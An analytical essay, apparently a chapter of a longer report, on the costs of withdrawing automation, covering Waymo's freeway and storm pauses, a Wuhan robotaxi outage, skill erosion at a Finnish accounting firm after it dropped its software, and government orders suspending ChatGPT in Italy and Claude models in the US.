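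The pause covered freeways but not slower streets, so its effect depended on the trip. A short ride across San Francisco was unaffected. For a longer trip, a rider could take a Waymo on slower streets or switch to a human driver. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), losing freeways could change routes, ride lengths and Waymo's cost compared with Uber or Lyft. Airport trips are an obvious example, and human drivers already provide many of them. Uber and Lyft made more than 10 million pickups and drop-offs at San Francisco's airport in 2025, or about 27,000 a day, according to Hoodline's *SFO Takes More Than $60M From Ride‑Hail Trips* (2026), a local news item written with AI assistance.

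The human fallback for freeway trips also had little time to weaken. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public on 12 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025), just under a year before the ban. Until then, human drivers had handled every freeway trip. The DMV announced the ban on 17 November, six days after it took effect. If losing freeway rides had seriously disrupted travel, the news would probably have come out sooner.

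Testing with a person at the wheel makes a partial withdrawal easier to end. Waymo has to prove that its cars can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles, and supervised driving lets it gather evidence without putting driverless cars back on the freeway.

The DMV barred Cruise, a small company, from carrying any passengers without a driver, but restricted Waymo, a large one, only on freeways. This is poor evidence that the cost of a full withdrawal deterred the DMV in Waymo's case, because the difference could be explained more simply by the companies' problems. Waymo's recent problems were on freeways, whereas the DMV doubted that Cruise's cars could respond safely to an injured pedestrian on any road. The DMV also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

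### How much human drivers could cover

Waymo's growth has made it harder to replace in San Francisco. The table shows how many more rides other providers would need to supply if Waymo withdrew completely, assuming its market share equals its share of rides. The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) reported the June 2025 share, an estimate by the data firm YipitData. The last share comes from *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, a profile by the private research firm Sacra.

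| Date | Waymo's share in San Francisco | Increase needed from others |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | about 1% | about 1% |
| January 2025 | over 14% | over 16% |
| June 2025 | 27% | 37% |
| Undated, by mid-2026 | about 25% | 33% |

These estimates use different methods, so the fall from 27% to 25% may not be real. The 2023 and January 2025 figures measure spending, and would overstate Waymo's share of rides if its fares were higher than average. Waymo's share has still clearly grown since 2023. Other companies could have replaced its rides then without a noticeable effect, but they would now need to provide about a third more rides.

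The burden would be far lighter across California as a whole. Donnelly, a blogger who cites state regulators' data, compares Waymo's one million paid rides in September 2025 with roughly 25 to 27 million Uber and Lyft trips in an average month. Human drivers would have had to provide about 4% more trips to replace Waymo. But a driver in Fresno can't pick up a rider in San Francisco, so the statewide average understates the effect in the places where a withdrawal would hurt most.

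In 2023, Cruise's riders could turn to Waymo, but a more recent California State Assembly paper describes Waymo as the only company with a permit to carry the public in driverless cars. If the DMV suspended Waymo, human drivers would have to cover nearly all of the lost rides.

On 18 November 2026, a storm brought San Francisco its heaviest rain for the date since 1918. Waymo had already reduced the number of cars on the road, and it stopped the service shortly after 11 a.m. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026) described a pause across the Bay Area, while Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that it affected only the city. Service returned the next day.

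A company with about a quarter of San Francisco's market thus stopped service at short notice, on a working day in bad weather. Engadget reported stalled cars and human drivers going around them, but did not report a shortage of rides. This is only weak evidence that Uber and Lyft drivers met the demand, because the article gave no fares or waiting times. Ride-hailing companies raise prices when drivers are scarce, so comparing fares before and during the pause would be a better measure, as it was for the 737 MAX. Heavy rain also complicates that comparison, because it can make people want a car or keep them at home.

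Waymo announced its next storm pause in advance. The pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of forecast floods and very high tides. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that Waymo would notify affected riders through its app. The mayor had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel that week, so demand was probably low, and the pause provides little evidence about how well human drivers could replace Waymo on a normal day.

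Coverage also depends on whether drivers stay in the job as robotaxis take their rides. In a hypothetical city, people book 100 rides an hour and human drivers could provide up to 120. Robotaxis then take 50 of those rides, and the total stays at 100.

| Drivers who leave | Most rides the rest could provide | Spare rides | Coverage if robotaxis stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 70 | 100% |
| A quarter | 90 | 40 | 80% |
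| Half | 60 | 10 | 20% |

If no drivers leave, robotaxis create spare capacity, because the same number of drivers share fewer rides. But those drivers earn less. If half of them leave, the rest are as busy as they were before the robotaxis came, and coverage falls to 20%. With robotaxis at 25% of the market, roughly Waymo's share in San Francisco, and a quarter of drivers gone, coverage would be 60%. Higher fares could raise coverage by drawing in occasional drivers.

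The evidence from San Francisco doesn't yet show this decline. According to Underscore SF, a local publication, Uber and Lyft drivers have complained of far fewer ride requests and blamed Waymo. The publication also reports that the number of drivers in the region had grown during and after the pandemic, which would also leave each driver with fewer requests. More drivers with fewer rides each would mean a stronger fallback for now, though perhaps not for long. Settling the question would require counts of active drivers, with their hours and earnings, over several years of robotaxi growth, because market shares measure rides or spending rather than people.

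It is also not clear that Waymo's rides mainly replace trips with human drivers. Earnest Analytics concluded that Waymo's gains in San Francisco came mostly from Uber. But YipitData (2026) found that, from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate among Uber customers who had started using Waymo as among those who had never used it. The Waymo users' average total rides over six months rose by 11%, from 22.8 to 25.3. This suggests that many Waymo rides were additional rather than replacements for Uber trips. The sample had only 268 Waymo users, all unusually heavy early adopters, so it may not represent the wider market.

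If many Waymo rides add to the rides human drivers give rather than replace them, drivers have less reason to leave, but a withdrawal would also send them riders they had never served. Some of those riders would presumably do without such rides, as they did before Waymo arrived.

A shortage of drivers would also be easier to fix than a shortage of pilots. Most adults can already drive, and a new ride-hailing driver needs a suitable car and a company's approval rather than years of training. Deskilling is therefore a minor risk, at least while most people still drive themselves. A gap of some weeks before enough drivers return is more likely, and people may be slow to sign up for work that will end when the robotaxis come back.

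Human drivers may be more dangerous than the robotaxis they replace, however. According to AFP, Waymo claims to have reduced serious crashes by 95% compared with human-driven vehicles. If that is right, moving riders to human drivers for months could cause more injuries than the fault that prompted the withdrawal. Cruise estimated that the fault in its cars would lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Both figures come from companies with an interest in keeping their cars on the road, and a low average crash rate doesn't excuse driving through a construction zone full of workers. But a regulator that considers only the withdrawn system's faults will underestimate the harm its order could cause.

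### The Wuhan outage and sudden failures

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis stopped in traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhan. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu that runs hundreds of cars in the city. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Some passengers climbed out on their own, but others were afraid to because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One car's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The article was published the day after the outage, so it does not establish whether Chinese authorities later restricted the service.

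Substitutes help people who have not yet started a trip, but even a large supply of idle taxis would not have helped a passenger stuck on that ring road. That passenger's situation depended on whether the doors opened, how quickly staff or police could reach the car, and whether it could still move to the side of the road. In an ordered withdrawal, an operator can stop accepting bookings and let its cars finish the trips under way, so nearly everyone affected still has a choice of transport.

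A sudden failure can also weaken the human fallback, because stalled robotaxis block the roads that taxis, buses and ambulances need. Waymo's cars obstructed junctions in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, and at least five got stuck in the storm of 18 November 2026. One passenger that day sat at a flooded junction for half an hour before Waymo's remote operators steered the car to the right-hand lane. The pause in service that followed kept other riders from getting stranded in the same way.

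California's rules for partial withdrawals now make this distinction. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes temporary zones that driverless cars may not enter during a public safety incident. Driverless cars already inside a zone must leave it rather than stop where they are.

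## A firm that switched off its accounting software

Ride-hailing drivers who stay in the job while robotaxis take some of their passengers keep their skill because they still drive. A group of accountants in Finland also stayed in their jobs, but software did one of their tasks for about seven years. When their employer dropped the software in 2015 and expected them to take the task back, they could not do it properly. The company found out only when a client spotted errors.

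*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) added more interviews and a causal model. The company withdrew a system from office work but kept the staff, so researchers can study lost skill separately from lost jobs.

### The company and the interviews

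The researchers called the company an IT service firm in 2018 and an accounting firm in 2023. Both papers describe a business with almost 1,000 employees that develops digital business solutions and financial processes. The 2023 paper adds that it has annual revenue of about €130 million and a unit that keeps the books of other companies, including energy companies. The company therefore provided both IT and financial services, and the events took place in its accounting unit, whose mistakes ended up in its clients' accounts.

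The researchers came across the case by accident. In November 2016 they were asking staff how automation affected accounting work when three experienced accountants said they were struggling to handle fixed assets without the old software. The researchers went back to find out why. By September 2020 they had held 25 interviews with 16 people, totalling almost 25 hours.

| When | Who | Interviews |
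|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | 9 accountants, a team leader and 3 managers at the company | 13 |
| March to June 2017 | 2 of the accountants, the team leader and the head of the unit | 4 |
| March 2017 and April 2020 | 2 managers at the software vendor and a director of the national association of accounting firms | 3 |
| April to September 2020 | 3 of the accountants, and the team leader twice | 5 |

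The researchers gave everyone a pseudonym. Sue had worked at the company for 15 years, and Amy and Mary had joined around the time the software arrived. John led their team.

### Depreciation by hand

A fixed asset is something a business buys to use for years, such as a machine. Depreciation spreads its price over those years as an expense. Finnish companies commonly write off an equal amount each year in their books but a percentage of the remaining value for tax, according to *Posting depreciation differences*, a Microsoft guide to its accounting software. The law requires them to calculate the difference and record it in their accounts.

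The Finnish Tax Administration's *Depreciation and full deductions for low value assets* gives the example of a restaurant owner who buys €30,000 of equipment and may deduct up to 25% of the remaining cost each year. Suppose a company makes the same purchase, writes it off in its books over five years and always claims the largest deduction allowed.

| Year | Planned write-off in the books | Most that tax law allows | Running total for tax minus running total in the books |
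|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €6,000 | €7,500 | +€1,500 |
| 2 | €6,000 | €5,625 | +€1,125 |
| 3 | €6,000 | €4,219 | −€656 |
| 4 | €6,000 | €3,164 | −€3,492 |
| 5 | €6,000 | €2,373 | −€7,119 |

A company cannot deduct more for tax than it has recorded as an expense, as the accounting firm Azets explains in *Company tax return in Finland*. To claim €7,500 in the first year, the accountant must therefore record an extra €1,500, called the depreciation difference, on top of the planned €6,000. The accountant reverses €375 of it in the second year and the remaining €1,125 in the third. That still leaves €656 of recorded expense that the company cannot yet deduct. Finnish accountants say this amount is "on the shelf", and they report it on a separate tax form so the company can use it later. By the end of the fifth year the equipment is worth nothing in the books, but the company has still not deducted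 €7,119 of its cost.

If the accountant forgets the extra €1,500 in the first year, the accounts and the tax return no longer match from then on. Every later year starts from the wrong balance, and the source of the mismatch gets harder to find.

The firm's clients owned large and complex collections of assets, which are harder to follow than a single purchase. For tax, a company puts its machinery into a single running balance. On Form 62 of the Finnish Tax Administration, it starts with last year's balance, adds purchases, subtracts the proceeds of sales and then deducts the year's depreciation. Its books still track each machine separately. A company can also claim less than the maximum depreciation, so the right figure depends partly on what the client wants. The accountants told the researchers that the rules changed often and that the official guidance offered little practical help,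 so they had to learn the work by doing it.

The software did nearly all of this. An accountant entered an asset's price and depreciation method, and the software calculated both sets of figures, recorded the difference and produced a report laid out like the tax form. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. It also supplied wording for replies to questions the tax office was likely to ask.

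### Why the company dropped it

Before 2008 the accountants managed fixed assets with a module that did not fit Finnish rules, so they had to do a lot of work by hand. The company then installed the specialised software alongside a new main accounting system. (In 2018 the researchers dated the software's use from 2005, but they gave 2008 in a later account based on more interviews.) After the installation, the frequent errors disappeared and questions from the tax office became rare.

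The company did take some precautions. It appointed one accountant as the "key user", who attended outside training and passed the lessons on to the team. The vendor offered courses and a manual, and users could press a key to see how the software had calculated a figure.

The software rarely failed, but in 2015 senior managers replaced it, along with the main accounting system, because they wanted one standard system for the whole company. The new system had no fixed-asset functions unless the company paid for modifications. Managers did not know how much work the old software had been doing. They expected that a fixed-asset accountant "should be able to do this" without it, Rinta-Kahila later told the Australian outlet Digital Nation for *AI and skillsets*.

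The accountants had a chance to ask for features before the change, but they could not request functions they did not know they were using. Sue recalled that the planners had left out what they regarded as a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated depreciation differences. The key user disliked the decision and left the company soon afterwards, taking much of the team's remaining knowledge.

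### Wrong accounts and a slow recovery

After the change, the accountants calculated depreciation in Excel, but nobody recorded the depreciation differences. Amy said the team "kind of didn't even know" that the old software had recorded them or that anyone needed to.

According to the 2023 account, clients and the tax agency began to ask some months later why balance sheets did not match, though Sue remembered it taking a year. By the time the team understood the problem, the missing entries covered two years. One client asked how it could trust the company's figures. The company had to hire consultants from the vendor whose software it had abandoned, who traced the differences and produced correct tax reports. Donna, an accountant, thought the company would otherwise have faced sanctions.

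The known harm to clients was incorrect accounts, questions from the tax agency and a loss of confidence. The researchers do not report that any client paid a penalty, and they do not say how many clients were affected or what the repair cost.

The accountants relearned the task partly by studying the software they had lost. They could still open its old client records, and they copied its report forms into Excel to work out how the software had reached its figures. This was enough for the simpler cases. They also read the software's manual and the tax law, and asked colleagues in other departments. The company ran workshops on sample cases and sent the accountants to Chamber of Commerce courses, this time making attendance compulsory. It also told them to write their own manuals. It kept paying the vendor for the hardest cases.

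By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, the team's skills were clearly improving, but the researchers give no date for a full recovery. Switching thus involved two years of training and consultancy for a single task that the company had never stopped employing people to do. The task also took more staff time than before. Fixed assets had been a sideline for Sue but now took up most of her working time.

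Managers at first rejected the accountants' pleas to build fixed-asset functions into the new system, because they thought the staff should have the knowledge themselves. But the company did not reject automation altogether, and later tried to automate some of the repetitive parts of the work. Rinta-Kahila (2024), in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, reports that the accounting manager still considered the old software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard.

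### How the skill wore away

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a diagram of causes that feed back on one another. A plus on an arrow means that a rise in one thing raises the next, and a minus means that a rise in one thing lowers the next. A loop with an odd number of minuses counteracts a change, as a thermostat does, and a loop with an even number amplifies it.

The diagram starts with a burdensome task, which people can make easier in two ways:

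- They can practise. A hard task demands attention (+), attention builds skill (+), and skill makes the task less of a burden (−). This loop corrects itself, but slowly, because learning takes time.
- They can hand the task over. A hard task encourages reliance on software (+), which reduces the burden (−). This loop also corrects itself, and it works at once.

The researchers adapted this pattern from the management writer Peter Senge, who calls it "shifting the burden". A tired person can sleep more or drink coffee, and coffee works faster. The quick solution has a side effect, however, which adds two loops that keep growing:

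- Among the staff, reliance breeds complacency (+), complacency reduces attention (−), and with less attention skill declines (+). The task then becomes harder for them to do (−), so they rely on the software even more (+).
- In the company, reliance improves performance (+), and good results make managers complacent (+). They enforce training less strictly (−), so attention falls (+) and skill falls with it (+). The task again becomes harder (−) and reliance grows (+).

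The researchers divide attention into three parts. All three declined at the company.

| Part of the work | What it requires | What the accountants did |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the activity | Following how each figure comes about | Rarely opened the software's explanations |
| Maintenance of competence | Keeping up with tax law | Attended training, but Amy often stopped listening because the vendor would update the software anyway |
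| Checking of output | Examining reports before they go to the tax office | Filed reports without further checks, and Mary pasted the software's wording into replies |

Each of these decisions was reasonable at the time, because the accountants were busy and checking a report that is almost always right seems pointless. Sue told the researchers that there had been no danger because the software worked. In Athow's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating...* (2025), an interview with two of the researchers, Esko Penttinen described the software as "too perfect". Less reliable software would have forced someone to look at the figures occasionally.

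Managers had no warning either. They saw fewer errors and more free time, and they never tested whether the accountants could still do the work. Only the key user had to take outside training. The researchers think outside pressure can prevent this kind of neglect in some professions, such as medicine, because society expects hospitals to keep their staff competent.

In the model, a function that explains how the software calculates can help staff learn, but it also reassures them that they can look up the answer if they need it. At this company, it seems to have reassured staff more than it taught them.

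One weakness of the diagram is that its loop through the staff uses a single quantity, the burden of the task, for both how hard the work feels and how hard it would be without the software. Between 2008 and 2015 the work felt easy, even as the accountants became less able to do it by hand. They did not feel the growing burden, so it could not have made them rely more on the software. Complacency and neglected training are enough to explain the decline in those years. The last step of the loop probably mattered only after the withdrawal, when the accountants asked for the software back.

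### Staff in post, fallback gone

The company had almost everything a human fallback needs, but its fixed-asset accountants lacked the necessary skill. They had permission to do the work and were legally responsible for it. They also had Excel and could still read the old records.

They lacked it for different reasons. Sue had done the work before 2008 but had forgotten much of it. Amy and Mary had worked with standard depreciation but never mastered the finer points, because the software already handled them. A refresher course might be enough for someone like Sue, but a newer colleague needs to learn what they were never taught. As experienced staff retire, more of the team needs this fuller training, even if the team's size and job titles stay the same.

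The failure was also harder to notice than the one in British air traffic control in 2023, where the shortfall was obvious almost immediately. The accountants kept producing reports, so a manager who counted reports would have seen coverage close to 100%. The correct measure is the share of reports that were right, which nobody knew until clients complained. Work goes undone when a fallback has too few people, but when the people lack skill, they do some of the work wrongly and the operator may pay for it twice.

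The vendor's consultants were the fallback that worked. They still understood the task because their company built and maintained the software. The firm could rely on them only because the vendor was still in business and nobody doubted its calculations. If the firm had withdrawn the software because the vendor had misunderstood the tax rules, that would have been a common-mode failure, and the firm could not have trusted the same consultants to repair the accounts.

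The case supports the claim that withdrawing automation costs more when people can no longer do the work, but it complicates the claim that this cost deters withdrawal. The managers did not know about the cost, and they went ahead partly because they believed they had a working fallback. An authority that counts staff could make the same mistake and order a withdrawal that costs much more than it expected. Hidden loss of skill can therefore lead to too many withdrawals as well as too few.

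Before switching the software off, the company could have asked the accountants to prepare one client's figures by hand and compared them with the software's report. The comparison would probably have exposed the missing depreciation difference. Penttinen and his colleague Joona Ruissalo recommended similar measures to Athow, including training without automation and regular audits in which staff must justify the results.

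### Weighing a single case

There is good evidence that something went wrong. Accountants and managers described the errors consistently, and the first interviews took place while the team was still struggling. The accountants also had little reason to invent a weakness that reflected badly on them, although those who wanted the software back had a motive to stress how hard the work was without it.

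The evidence for the cause is weaker. Only four of the people interviewed had lost the skill themselves, and they were looking back over many years. Nobody tested them before, during or after the firm's use of the software. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say when the skills faded, so it may have taken one year or seven.

A badly managed change of systems could explain part of what happened. The planners left out a necessary function, and no one gave the accountants a list of what the old software did. Even a skilled accountant can miss a step in those conditions. The key user's departure made matters worse, and might have caused trouble even in a team that was not complacent. But these problems do not explain everything. The director at the national association said that every accountant should in principle be able to manage depreciation, and this team needed about two years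 to show clear improvement, far longer than it would have taken to correct a simple oversight.

Earlier research on whether software erodes its users' skills is mixed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite studies in which auditors who used decision software for a long time knew less, but also a study by Sayed that found no loss of skill among users of company-wide planning software. They suggest the findings may differ because the loss stays hidden while the software is running. This is plausible, but it could also be used to explain away any study that finds no loss. A fair test would be to take the software away for a while and measure how people perform. The researchers proposed comparing similar companies that had used the same software, some of which had since given it up.

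No one appears to have published such a comparison or repeated the study elsewhere. The closest thing is a check in late 2022 and early 2023, when the researchers presented the model to two people at each of two other accounting companies. All four considered skill loss a real problem and found the model useful. But the researchers had chosen them partly for their interest in the subject, and asked for their opinions without examining their skills or their companies' records, so the answers show only that the account seems plausible to people in the trade.

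Later publications do not add a second case. *Navigating the Challenges of Cognitive Automation*, by Rinta-Kahila, Ruissalo and colleagues, turns the subject into a teaching case. University of Passau's *The AI knowledge trap* (2026) announces a study by other researchers on a related but different problem. They argue that companies can lose expertise through AI without noticing, and that the quality of the AI may then suffer.

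Unlike today's AI agents, the software also followed fixed rules, so the accountants could work backwards from its reports to its method. An agent built on a language model has no such rules to recover, so people might find it harder to relearn a task from its past work. But the accountants stopped checking the software because it was almost never wrong. People who notice an agent's mistakes have a reason to keep checking its work and may retain more of their skill, at least until the agent becomes as reliable as the software was.

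## Government orders to stop using AI models

The Finnish company dropped its software by choice, but governments have ordered people to stop using AI models at least three times since 2023. Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot ChatGPT in April 2023. In early 2026 the US government told the Pentagon to remove all products made by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. That June the government also restricted Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had just released.

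The three orders hit users who had built very different amounts of work around the model.

| | ChatGPT in Italy | Claude Fable 5 | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the order | About 4 months | 3 days | More than a year |
| Work built around it | Little, since most people consulted it through a website | Almost none | An intelligence platform, custom workflows and software tools |
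| What people used instead | Their own skills, other AI tools, or ChatGPT through a workaround | Older Claude models | ChatGPT, Grok and other models, with Excel for some tasks |
| Duration | About 4 weeks | Under 3 weeks | About 7 months to remove, with no return by October 2026 |

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The Italian authority announced its block on 31 March 2023 and enforced it from the next day. It argued that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

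Because the block began suddenly and applied only to Italy, economists could compare programmers there with programmers elsewhere. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to follow 8,193 people, 1,786 in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. They used difference-in-differences, as in the study of air fares after the 737 MAX grounding. Their main measure was whether, on a given day, a programmer published a release, a finished version of a program that others can install.

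In the first two working days of the block, Italian programmers who listed a company or other organisation on their profiles were about 50% less likely to publish a release. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant effect over the next three working days. Releases are rare, so the absolute drop was small. About 2.4% of these programmers published one on a normal day, and the block lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. Among the roughly 960 Italians in this group, that meant about two dozen fewer releases over two days. The economists found no clear fall on three broader measures of activity, or among programmers who listed no organisation.

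Many Italians looked for ways round the block, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Italian Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Use of Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to an anonymous network, was about 9% higher over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had produced less because they were busy finding workarounds, but could not observe which programmers had done so.

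They have since replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which no longer reports the 50% drop. It covers more than 36,000 programmers and adds Spain to the comparison. Over the first four working days of the block, they found no significant change in how likely Italian programmers were to produce something on a given day. The estimate is precise enough to make a fall of more than about 4% unlikely. However, the programmers became about a third less likely to close issues, which means resolving bug reports and requests. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. ChatGPT may have been slowing these programmers down with wrong answers, or it may have been distracting them.

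*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. It estimates that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, code changes and requests to merge changes. It also estimates that the use of new programming languages fell by 8.4% as a result. In its data, novices gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT, which is the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. The longer period can capture losses that build up too slowly to show in four days, but it also gives Italian programmers more time to diverge from those in France and Portugal for unrelated reasons.

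If the 6.4% figure is right, coverage during the block averaged about 94%. That average includes programmers who had never used ChatGPT. If only a third of all the programmers had used it and the rest lost nothing, the users' output fell by about 19%.

Even that would be a modest loss, and several things limited it. Programmers had used ChatGPT for only about four months, so they could still write code without it. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also runs on OpenAI's technology, stayed available, as did the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. Anyone with a VPN could keep using ChatGPT, although Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid VPNs on their networks. The Italian figures therefore cannot show how much work programmers could have done without any AI tools.

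### Three days of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, it received an export-control directive from the US government, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offered only to selected users. The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had been shown found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other publicly available models could also find. Anthropic complied but disputed the decision.

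The directive was formally a partial withdrawal, because Americans could have kept their access. But it also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company decided it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. It probably had no quick way to check each user's nationality. Before restricting some users, an authority needs to know whether the supplier can distinguish them from the rest, or it may cut off far more people than it intended.

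In late June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. It relaxed its restrictions further on 30 June, and by 1 July Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption, but neither its statement nor Bove's article estimates anyone's losses, which were probably small. Anthropic kept all its other models running, so customers could go back to Opus 4.8, the older model they had been using a few days earlier. They went without whatever Fable 5 did better for less than three weeks, and lost any work they had already moved to it. Fable 5 was only three days old when it was withdrawn, so hardly anyone could have cut staff or redesigned a process around it.

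Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak. That number measures how many people could use the model, not how many depended on it. Customers had had access to the model for three days, so their earlier ways of working were still largely in place.

The episode suggests that withdrawing a model is least disruptive just after release, before people come to depend on it. But an authority also has the least evidence of harm then, because evidence accumulates as people use the model. Testing before release is one way to get evidence sooner, and Anthropic agreed as part of the settlement to let federal authorities examine its most advanced models before it released them. According to Bove, Politico had reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted government requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

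### The order to remove Claude from the Pentagon

The Pentagon had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic supplied it through Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the military. In February 2026 Claude was the only model available on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available on unclassified systems.

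The order grew out of a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted the contract to bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". According to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the Pentagon's negotiations, said that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred the disputed uses. Officials also thought it unworkable to argue with a supplier over individual uses. Amodei said that the disputed uses would be "contrary to American values", and that AI could give the government vast new powers of surveillance.

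After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a company's products from military systems. Sources date this differently because it happened in stages:

- On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation on the social network X.
- On 3 March Hegseth made the formal determination, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon's letters to Anthropic carry the same date.
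- On 5 March the Pentagon said publicly that it had informed Anthropic and that the designation was "effective immediately", as Fortune (2026) reported.

No American company had been labelled a supply-chain risk before, according to Quartz (2026). Hegseth told lawmakers that his decision rested partly on a risk analysis by the department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. In August a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic over the wider restrictions on agencies and contractors, calling the government's record of its reasons "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected Anthropic's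 claim that the Pentagon had punished it for its views. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering a further appeal.

On 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, sent a memo giving commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Claude, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Hegseth's six-month deadline, counted from 27 February, fell a few days earlier. The memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. It also gave contractors 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work.

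Only Davies could grant exemptions. A unit could apply if it used Claude for mission-critical work that directly supported national security operations and "no viable alternative" existed, and it had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. The order thus made the lack of a fallback a formal condition for an exemption, and a unit that could do the work another way had to remove Claude on time.

### What the Pentagon had to replace

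A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns and summarise the results. Much of this work ran through Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir operates. Staff used Claude and other models to identify potential targets from satellite images and drone footage, and to help write one-page briefs for senior officers. These details come from a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

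Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, described Claude's role in these operations as closer to that of a chatbot than of an agent acting freely. It sat on top of existing software and could not fire a weapon, she said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. But Reuters, in a report carried by Military Times, found that developers had also built agents to search large amounts of data and that many people wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

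Replacing Claude therefore involved several jobs, and they took very different amounts of time:

- Installing another model is quick. A source close to Palantir called it "simple", and Scientific American put the time at minutes.
- Rebuilding workflows is slower. A workflow here is a series of automated tasks, and Palantir had used Claude Code to build several of those in Maven. It would have to rebuild parts of the software as well as change the model.
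- Security approval may be slower still. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that it could take months.
- Users have to learn the new model's faults. Kahn worried that staff would keep checking for the mistakes Claude tended to make and miss the different ones made by its replacement.

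Some of this delay comes from slow software approval rather than dependence on AI. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months". A slow approval process makes any software harder to replace, even software that does little.

One official told Reuters that staff had gone back to doing some tasks by hand, such as searching large datasets with tools like Microsoft Excel. This is the clearest sign of a human fallback in any of the three cases, and it shows that some staff still had the skill and tools to do the work. The official called the change wasteful but did not say how many tasks were affected or how much longer they took. Saunders spoke of lost productivity.

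People could hardly have done all of the AI's work at the same pace. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. If that is right, the workload had grown along with the military's capacity, and bringing back as many analysts as it had before Claude would have covered only part of the work. A commander could also respond by examining fewer targets.

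### Forecasts and delays

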